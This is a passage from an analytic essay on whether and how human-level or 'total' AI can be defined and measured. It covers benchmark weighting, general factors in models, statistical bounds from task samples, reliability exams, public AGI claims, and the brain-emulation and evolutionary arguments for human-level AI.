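The score under the strict rule depends on how finely someone divides the list, because a longer list includes more skills that a machine might fail at. When Fourati takes the geometric mean inside each domain as well, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70 to 19, or to 5 if all the subskills count equally, and its hearing score drops from 60 to nearly zero.

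### The case against any single scale

Fourati keeps the idea of a scale but changes the formula. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think that no formula can work. They reject the "linear model", which holds that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent, and that AI progresses from narrow systems past human level to superintelligence.

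On one definition, intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are a huge number of both, and nobody has a privileged way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. Even if someone builds a model for measuring intelligence with a careful list of task types, sensible weights, and a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important, there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different answer.

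GPT-5's total score depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, the score would be 32 instead of 57. If knowledge, literacy and mathematics shared half equally and the other seven domains shared the rest equally, it would be 68. Someone who considers learning essential to a mind will prefer the first weighting, and someone who wants a research assistant may prefer the second. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

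Chilson and Schwitzgebel also object to using people as the standard, since apes presumably have general intelligence too, and people can't multiply long numbers quickly or sense electric fields in water. This objection matters less here because the question is whether machines will match people, which calls for a human standard. But that standard should not be treated as a neutral measure of intelligence.

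Chilson and Schwitzgebel take their main example from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses the term "savant systems" for AI that exceeds people in at least one area and falls well short in others. Her examples include chatbots that surpassed people in several ways but struggled with counting. Such a system is too broad to be narrow AI, but it is neither like a normal person nor a superintelligence. The name alludes to savant syndrome, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that many autistic people find that label objectionable. Their own term, "strange intelligence", covers any unfamiliar pattern of abilities, including surprising mistakes in a domain where the system is otherwise brilliant.

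If they are right, one common argument that progress will lead to human-level AI fails. On a single scale, a machine that starts below people and ends above them must pass human level on the way. Without such a scale, a machine could go from far below people to far above them in most domains without ever resembling a person. Schneider warns that anyone who waits for human-like AI as a sign that superintelligence is near may miss its approach.

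A single silly mistake also doesn't by itself prove that a machine lacks general intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions and are still considered generally intelligent. A mistake does count against total AI if it shows that the machine lacks an ability within the range.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. Their argument doesn't really support this much stronger claim. The difference in construction is a good reason to expect machines to have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but little reason to expect them to fall below human level in any domain. If people score 100 in every domain, a machine that scores 150 in one and 1,000 in another is very uneven but still ahead in both.

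### Do abilities rise and fall together?

The obvious reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor, g, explains the pattern. If abilities are correlated in this way, a single number can summarise many of them, and the choice of weights matters less because most weightings rank people in much the same order.

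The evidence reviewed in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) strongly supports this pattern. One factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in people's scores across a set of tests. When researchers extract the factor from independently built sets of tests, the results correlate at above 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that human intellectual skills correlate poorly, but the evidence is mostly against this claim.

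It is less clear what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, but the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small processes that overlap from test to test, or if abilities helped each other to grow. The cause hardly matters for making a scale, since a summary can be accurate whatever produces the pattern. However, g still leaves out roughly half of the differences between people.

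Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a better answer, which is that g describes one species. Puzzle-solving may go with other abilities in people and not in machines. Researchers can test this by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, and several have:

- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. One covered 29 language models and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tests. The other, by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, found 0.73, with a general factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Krakauer puts its sample at 591 models.
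- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- Krakauer finds that one factor explains 90 per cent among 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

So machines have a general factor in the statistical sense, and it looks stronger than the human one. This is less impressive than it sounds, partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes scores correlate even if nothing else connects the abilities. When Krakauer removes the effect of release date, the figure falls from 90 to a still high 77 per cent. Models also learn from much the same internet text, and their developers work to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* warns that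 many benchmarks may measure the same thing.

Krakauer also thinks that the factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks it explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The decline may be real, but, as Krakauer says, four models are far too few to establish it. When he added models one at a time to a growing pool, the factor continued to explain more than 90 per cent of the variance on the same benchmarks.

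Even a perfect general factor in machines wouldn't put machines and people on one scale, because correlations between machines' scores show only how machines differ from one another. Suppose a typical adult scores 100 for both knowledge and memory, while three machines score 120, 240 and 360 for knowledge and 10, 20 and 30 for memory. The machines' two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and a single factor explains all the differences between them. Yet every machine scores above the typical adult for knowledge and far below for memory.

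*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight capabilities for a group of AI systems and finds that the systems have broadly the same strengths and weaknesses but differ in overall level. Knowledge of facts, language and social cognition are among the strongest capabilities. Planning actions and object permanence (knowing that things still exist when they are out of sight) are among the weakest. One could therefore rank these systems fairly sensibly on a single scale, even though all of them are uneven in ability.

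Correlations also can't reveal an ability that all the models lack. If every model scores zero for memory storage, there are no differences for a factor to explain, so memory storage has no effect on the analysis, even though it is the ability that matters most to the question of total AI.

The psychological reply therefore supports a rough scale for people and, more tentatively, a separate one for language models. The evidence does not show that the two scales measure the same thing, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a joint scale stands.

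### What "surpass" can still mean

One system surpasses another over a stated list of domains if it is at least as good in every domain and better in at least one. This definition doesn't require a joint scale, because we compare the systems within each domain and don't have to weigh memory against mathematics.

GPT-5 surpassed GPT-4 in this sense, scoring higher in seven of the ten domains and the same in the other three. The two weightings that gave GPT-5 scores of 32 and 68 give GPT-4 scores of 15 and 36, respectively. The scores depend heavily on the weighting, but GPT-5 is ahead under both. GPT-4 cannot outscore GPT-5 on any scale where doing better in a domain never lowers the total. The ranking of two systems can vary between such scales only when each system is ahead in at least one domain.

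Neither GPT-5 nor people surpassed the other in every ability. GPT-5 had far more knowledge than any person but could store no new memories. The adult seems to match or beat GPT-5 on all ten scores, but only because the scores are capped. We can't say whether GPT-5 was "more intelligent" until someone chooses how to weight the abilities, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that this choice will be partly arbitrary.

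Good's ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses people in all intellectual activities, fits this sense of the word as it stands, and Chalmers gives a version of his argument that doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. Total AI fits too, and could even be a strange intelligence, with very uneven abilities, as long as the lowest of them reached the human standard.

For each of their ten faculties, Burnell and colleagues would calculate the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample across the whole list. They considered a stricter standard, the top human score in every faculty, but the reliability of a maximum set by one person is hard to judge, and even a large sample would probably miss the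 most able people alive.

Compensability remains within each faculty, because combining many tasks into one score lets strong results on some offset weak results on others. Burnell and colleagues suggest using either a simple aggregate or a statistical model that accounts for each task's difficulty. With either method, a machine could score higher than most people on memory overall and still be unable to remember a face.

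## What evidence would each claim need?

A single good demonstration is enough to show that a machine matches people at one particular thing. Showing that it matches them at everything in a range is much harder, because the claim covers every task in the range, including those that nobody has tried. Even a very long list of successes would therefore leave the claim unproven, although one lasting failure would refute it.

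A prediction of human-level machines by 2040 can be checked at the end of that year. The arrival of such a machine would confirm the continuation claim, but because that claim has no deadline, waiting could not refute it while progress continued. Confirming the method claim would also require knowing how the machine's developers made it. A failure today refutes only the claim that today's machines are already total.

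A good demonstration rules out luck, hidden help and the possibility that the system had already seen the answer. OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does this unusually well, because nobody had the answer beforehand and a computer checked the steps. But it demonstrates the ability only of the system that found the proof. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that an internal OpenAI model found it, while GPT-6 Astra, the model on sale, only formalised and verified the result.

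People can easily overlook the help a model gets in everyday work. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It did, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Strictly, this showed only that the model could move playlists with a person supervising it.

A failure is lasting if it comes back when someone repeats or rewords the task, and it counts only if the people in the comparison can do the task reliably. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss a hard case, in which someone alters a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program consistently mislabels it. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Later experiments suggested that the programs respond to real features of the image that people can't see,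 so the mistakes aren't necessarily stupid. They are still mistakes by the human standard, because a machine that keeps mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle can't do something that nearly any sighted adult can. Whether this disqualifies the machine as total AI depends on whether the stated range includes altered photographs.

### How much a sample of tasks can show

Since nobody can try every task, testers try some and generalise to the rest, much as a factory inspects a few hundred bolts from a large batch. Suppose that a system fails a proportion p of the tasks in a range. If a tester draws n tasks at random and the results are independent, the chance that the system passes all of them is

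(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would pass all n tasks less than 5 per cent of the time. So if a system passes them all, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n.

The table gives the exact bound for several sample sizes. Its last column is for a system that is perfect except on the one task in a thousand that requires an ability it completely lacks.

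| Random tasks, all passed | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance that the system lacking the ability would pass them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 544 | 0.55% | 58% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

The bound shrinks as the sample grows but never reaches zero. After 544 tasks without a failure, the system may still fail one task in two hundred. Those failures could be occasional errors across many abilities, or they could all come from one ability the system lacks entirely. Occasional errors are compatible with total AI if people make them as often, but a missing ability is not.

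The bound also holds only for the population of tasks from which the tester sampled. Nobody has a list of all human abilities or an agreed count of the tasks that belong to each, so nobody can sample from them at random. Benchmark designers usually choose questions that have short answers a computer can mark and that at least some models still get wrong. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level academic questions, left out every question that leading models could already answer. Low scores on the remaining questions therefore revealed little about how often the same models failed at academic questions in general.

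Choosing questions in this way also keeps those whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers them correctly appears to fail. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or made no physical sense. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84 per cent. Anyone who wants to use a failed question to refute a total claim should therefore first check the question and its official answer.

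### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for failures on tasks that people find easy. The group, all at Google, started with social-media posts in which users had caught leading models making elementary mistakes. They expanded this collection to 500 questions, sorted them into 23 skills, such as counting objects or obeying a rule about format, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a new question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that failure by a leading model would look absurd.

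The finished exam covers 20 of the skills and has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a neon sign, and the answer is the colour of the third letter of each word, in order. Another involves counting the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues calculated a stricter score, which counts a family of four variants only if the model solves all of them consistently across repeated attempts. The five models averaged 86 per cent on this score, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. All five reached 100 per cent on the most lenient score, which requires only one success among several attempts.

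A system that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time (0.97^4). This accounts for much of the drop from about 97 to 86. The strict score therefore mostly reflects how a small error rate compounds when every answer must be right, rather than a separate weakness.

Errors compound in the same way over a long job, as in Aguirre's 20-step example. If the steps are independent, a system that gets 98 per cent of them right finishes the job 67 per cent of the time. To finish 95 per cent of the time, it would need to get about 99.7 per cent of the steps right. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a score of 96 to 98 per cent could fail most multi-step tasks. This is true only if every mistake is fatal and the tasks have at least 17 steps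 at 96 per cent, or 35 at 98. A system will do better than this calculation predicts if it notices and corrects its mistakes, or if its mistakes cluster, because several mistakes in one job spoil only that job. It is safer to give the system long jobs and count how many it finishes, which is how researchers measure time horizons.

The lenient score matters most for the partial claim. The best models could get these questions right, so they had the abilities in some sense, but they did not use them every time. The total claim requires them to use those abilities about as dependably as people do. People miscount coffee mugs too, so the fair comparison is with how often people fail the same families of questions, not with a perfect score.

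Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Most of these errors were misjudged positions, directions or paths, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped far less with them than with text. Only 58 per cent of the questions include an image, so vision seems to be a weakness.

The exam still gives a poor estimate of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Every family began with a question that a model had already got wrong, so the failure rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary easy questions. But the exam contains only single questions with written answers, and a system could pass it without being able to remember last week's conversation or finish a long job. So even a perfect score would not justify the 0.55 per cent bound for human tasks as a whole. The bound is too low even for questions of this kind, because the four questions in each family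 are so alike. Treating each family as a single test leaves 136 tests and a bound of 2.2 per cent.

### Memory, harnesses and borrowed tests

Models learn from much of the internet, so once a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a high score may reflect memory. This undermines even a partial claim, since recalling a solution doesn't show that a model could find one. Designers therefore keep some questions private, as Kelly and colleagues do with 432 of their 544. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) also describes a private set, which lets the exam's makers check whether models fit the public questions too closely.

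A score also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 in OpenAI's own harness, which preserved its reasoning between requests, than in the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. For a partial claim, the better harness is fair as long as it contains no hints about the task. For a total claim, the system has to use the same harness for everything. If testers choose the best harness for each benchmark and then combine the results, they may credit one system with abilities that no single version of it has.

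Tests that work for people can fail for machines. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* argues that a person who passes the bar exam has shown some ability to practise law, but a machine that passes it may have shown only that it can pass the exam. The exam covers a small part of a lawyer's work. It is useful because people who can pass it can nearly always do many other things it doesn't cover, such as remembering what a client said the day before. We can't assume the same of a machine without checking. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a psychological test's long use with people shows that its procedure is repeatable, but not that it measures the same property in a machine.

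Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply this objection to IQ tests, on which language models already score above the human average. The objection is strong against any single test but weaker against a large and varied set of tests, because fewer abilities have to be assumed. People credit one another with general intelligence without testing every ability, because general intelligence best explains the behavior they see, and some researchers apply the same reasoning to machines.

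### Three tests of generality

The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is general. Several people have still proposed broad tests.

Turing's imitation game can test anything people can discuss in typed conversation. He chose a question-and-answer format because it could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", a remark that IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* quotes. The interrogator also invents the questions on the spot, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list, as they can with most benchmarks. But a short conversation gives a very small sample. Five minutes might allow ten questions, and even if they were chosen at random, ten good answers would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. A five-minute pass therefore supports only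 the partial claim that a machine can hold a convincing short conversation. A longer game with expert interrogators would be better evidence, though still only about abilities that show up in text. A failure proves little, because a machine can give itself away by calculating too fast or by admitting what it is.

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test, which machines pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The proportion of jobs they can do measures their progress. A full pass would be far better evidence than a conversation, because jobs last for months and mix many skills, but it would leave out everything people do without pay. Nilsson also wrote of "programs" in the plural, so a different machine could do each job, and a pass would not establish total AI even over the range of paid work. A failure at one job would show that machines do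 not yet cover this range, provided that the machine did the work badly and was not merely kept out by the law or customers.

Testing whole jobs is slow and expensive, so testers use pieces of them. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* objects that these are one-off tasks rather than a job that someone holds for months. A researcher at Epoch AI came closer to Nilsson's idea by giving AI systems tasks from his own job. He counted a task as done only if he would want to use the result in practice, which is a sensible standard for any employment test. One system, asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, managed some of it but handled the footnotes badly. Newer systems may do better. The researcher also cautioned that he did not expect to lose his job by early 2029, even if AI succeeded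 at these tasks by then.

The third proposal is a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, and *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets the pass mark at eight. If AI reaches it by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000.

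The tasks fall into three levels:

- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film, discussing a new novel, writing a short biography or obituary without inventing anything, and learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- Two require an expert: writing a persuasive legal brief with no invented cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code.
- Four are at the level of the most able people: books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and the translation of published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

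Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, and the cognitive tasks they chose are heavily weighted towards reading and writing. Ten completely separate systems would not count. Developers may adapt a system to each task, but only with modest resources. Marcus and Brundage suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, and such a system would certainly be hard to call narrow. But even if the ten tasks were a random sample, eight successes would not rule out a failure rate of about 50 per cent. The system would also be partial AI if its two failures were following a film and learning a video game, which most adults can do. Conversely, a machine that exactly matched a typical adult at every cognitive task would fall short of eight, because a typical adult can do only about four of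 the ten. Roytburg presents the list as a concrete version of the well-educated adult standard, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay.

Marcus estimated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. However, he has a stake in the answer, and a panel of judges will decide the bet.

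### Judging an announcement of AGI

When somebody announces that AGI has arrived, the announcement can be no clearer than the definition behind it. Aguilera Briones proposes five criteria for deciding whether a definition can settle such a claim in public, and rates each definition low, partial or high on every one:

1. Competent people can turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
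2. It requires breadth, either across a set of domains that nobody can quietly change after seeing the results or through success in conditions for which the system was not prepared.
3. It specifies whether the system must set its own goals or may rely on prompts.
4. It names the standard precisely, including which people the system has to match.
5. It keeps its meaning over time, so that nobody can move the threshold after the results are in.

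He separately audits who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. He gives this audit no score because an interested party can still be right. He also refuses to add up the other five because a total would hide the disagreements.

None of the five kinds of definition he examined rated high on every criterion. Definitions based on human psychological tests and on learning efficiency did best, with three high ratings each. Defining AGI as beating people at many tasks did worst, with four low ratings, mainly because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks and the people. These ratings are also one author's judgment, but the criteria are still useful, as a recent announcement shows.

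In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that Astra had achieved AGI. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg notes that he did not mention this benchmark in September. AGI Society found no definition, test or threshold in his statement, or in a similar one by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Huang's claim therefore fails the first criterion, regardless of what Astra can do. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the claim. He does, because Nvidia sells the chips used to train Astra. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else certify the result.

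The bet between Marcus and Brundage does better on most of these points. They fixed the tasks, the pass mark and the deadline in advance, they have opposite interests in the outcome, and they must agree on the judges. It is weak on the first criterion, because competent judges could easily disagree about whether a screenplay deserves an Oscar.

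## Do the brain and evolution show that human-level machines are possible?

Nobody has demonstrated a total AI, but human brains have human-level intelligence, and evolution produced them through an unplanned process. Chalmers uses these two facts to support his equivalence premise, the claim that human-level AI will exist before long. He argues that people will be able to copy the brain, and that engineers should be able to produce deliberately what evolution produced.

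### The emulation argument

To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce, at least roughly, how its owner behaves. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

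Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys appear to be machines in this sense, and biology gives little reason to think that brains are different. Someone could still hold that a nonphysical mind changes how nerve cells behave. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he is sympathetic to milder forms of dualism and does not consider the question entirely settled.

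If the first premise is true, at least one machine has human-level intelligence, so the laws of nature allow such machines. The possibility claim adds only that people could build one, and the machine need not be an ordinary computer. If thinking depends on a physical process that no computation can reproduce, as a few philosophers and physicists believe, engineers might build that process into the machine.

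The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation must behave roughly as the person would, and for this argument Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. Whether the emulation would feel anything is a separate question.

The argument relies on technical progress in its second premise, which Chalmers supports in two ways. First, he says that one can in principle simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. This doesn't show that anyone ever will, since the simulation might need a computer the size of a planet. Second, he says that people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This is an inference from progress, and it needs evidence. Replying to critics in 2012, Chalmers guessed that simulating individual cells and their changing connections would take until about 2100. He allowed another century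 for the remaining structure of the brain and a third century for the body and its surroundings, and admitted that these guesses "are not science".

A faithful emulation of a brain would avoid the main obstacle to total AI, which is that developers who train a model may miss some abilities. The copy would have every ability the original had, including those nobody had thought to list. But it would match only that one person, so a copy of someone with a poor memory would still fall short of the typical adult.

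### What an emulation needs

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, so copying behaviour is not enough. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Schons does say, in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that language models are "in a sense" brain simulators.

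To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People then correct the software's mistakes to produce a connectome, or wiring map. Finally, researchers write equations for the neurons and synapses, adjust them to fit the recordings, and connect the model to a real or simulated body.

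The table shows how far mapping and recording have come. It draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues, with newer figures for the fruit fly.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded individually at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several individuals | About half |
| Young zebrafish | More than 70,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way in 2025 | About 80% of the brain |
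| Fruit fly | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion in the brain | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 with one probe |

The fly maps have improved quickly. A 2024 map covered the roughly 140,000 neurons in a female's brain. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, bringing the total to about 160,000 neurons, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. A map of a male, published in September, has more than 166,000, Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports. In the human sample, by contrast, software found about 16,000 cells, but people had fully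 checked only 104 of them when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

Mapping is also getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map, finished in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and at $1, $86 billion. Much of the saving comes from AI. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that photographing a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer software has since cut the cost of correction to about that of the photography.

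So mapping the wiring of a human brain looks like a very large engineering project with no known barrier in principle. Recording the activity of its neurons is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will probably never be possible, because methods that cover the whole brain can't distinguish individual neurons, and methods that can cover only a tiny part of it. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure predicts its behaviour, then applying those rules to larger brains. One study of mice offers some support, having found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength.

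The roundworm shows how much a wiring map can leave out. The animal has only 300 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their wiring for forty years, but nobody has faithfully emulated it. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted. Some bypass the synapses, as chemicals that drift between cells. The best recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl and some simple sensing.

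Claims about emulated flies also need care. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said that it had connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which then showed several behaviours. Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from a paper published in 2024 and that the company had not released the link to the body, which was the new part. After the male fly map appeared, people also posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly shown playing Beat Saber had learned one song and could not play others.

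Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain already exist, but they do not copy any particular person's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its makers estimated the connections from brain scans that cannot show single neurons. The simulated activity resembled a person's scans fairly well, but that falls far short of reproducing what the person could do.

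Learning is another gap, and it may be the most serious one for total AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with the help of an AI model, points out that most emulation projects keep the strength of the synapses fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form lasting memories, so it would be partial AI for the same reason as GPT-5. Nobody knows the rules by which synapses change over hours and days, partly because the methods that show synapses clearly destroy the tissue, so the same synapses cannot be observed again later.

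Emulation has better near-term prospects for small brains than for human ones. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the larger State of Brain Emulation Report, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The summary describes human brain emulation as an international project that is a decade or more away, and predicts that AGI will arrive by other means first.

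### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight. It varies organisms at random and keeps those that leave more offspring. Engineers can think ahead, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster. As with the emulation argument, the first premise concerns what is possible, and the second adds assumptions about human skill and time.

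*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution. The first is that engineers will run an artificial version of natural selection, in which a computer generates many programs, tests them for intelligence, alters the best ones and repeats. The second is that evolution's success only suggests that the problem is not terribly hard, so engineers will probably solve it in their own way. The second argument also assumes that engineers are good at solving problems that evolution could solve, and the evidence for that has to come from outside evolution. Someone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

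Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom see a difficulty in inferring this from the fact that it evolved.

### Every observer's ancestors were successful

Suppose that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Anyone who wonders how hard intelligence is to evolve must live on one of those planets, so they will find that it evolved there. They would find the same thing if intelligence evolved on nearly every planet with life. This is an observation selection effect, and it resembles estimating the odds of a lottery by interviewing only winners.

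Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows all this discovers that their room is one of the first ten, and must judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

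- Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all the observers of their kind. Heads and tails start out equally likely. A low room number is certain after heads but has a 1 per cent chance after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely, a probability of 100/101.
- The self-indication assumption adds that a person's existence is itself evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails starts out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. The low room number cancels this, and the probability of heads is one half.

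If people apply the self-sampling assumption to intelligent beings, they can't infer from their own evolution whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. The self-indication assumption, by contrast, strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce far more beings like us. In the example above, it multiplies the odds by about 10^1000, which would overwhelm any contrary finding in biology. Chalmers has some sympathy for this assumption. But under it, anyone who thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like them must be certain that it does. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some will object to drawing such strong conclusions from almost no evidence. It seems wiser to ask what the biological record can show without the self-indication assumption.

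The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved at least once, among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, but octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and elephants are about as clever as some apes. Biologists call this convergent evolution, and it is good evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal did not take extraordinary luck.

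This evidence covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so the lucky step could have been the evolution of the first neurons, or of some obscure gene that made later brains possible. No other living species has reached human level, but this is only weak evidence that the last stage is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following, as people did by driving their closest relatives extinct. Octopus brains might also work in a way that could never develop into a human-level mind, much as a chess program doesn't develop the ability to hold a conversation.

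The timing of evolution provides a second clue. Call a step hard if it would typically take longer than the Earth's whole habitable lifetime. The chance of completing n hard steps, one after another, within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among similar planets where intelligence appears in time, the share where it appears at least this early is therefore about

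(4.5 / 5.6)^n

This probability is 80 per cent for one hard step, a little over 20 per cent for seven, and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

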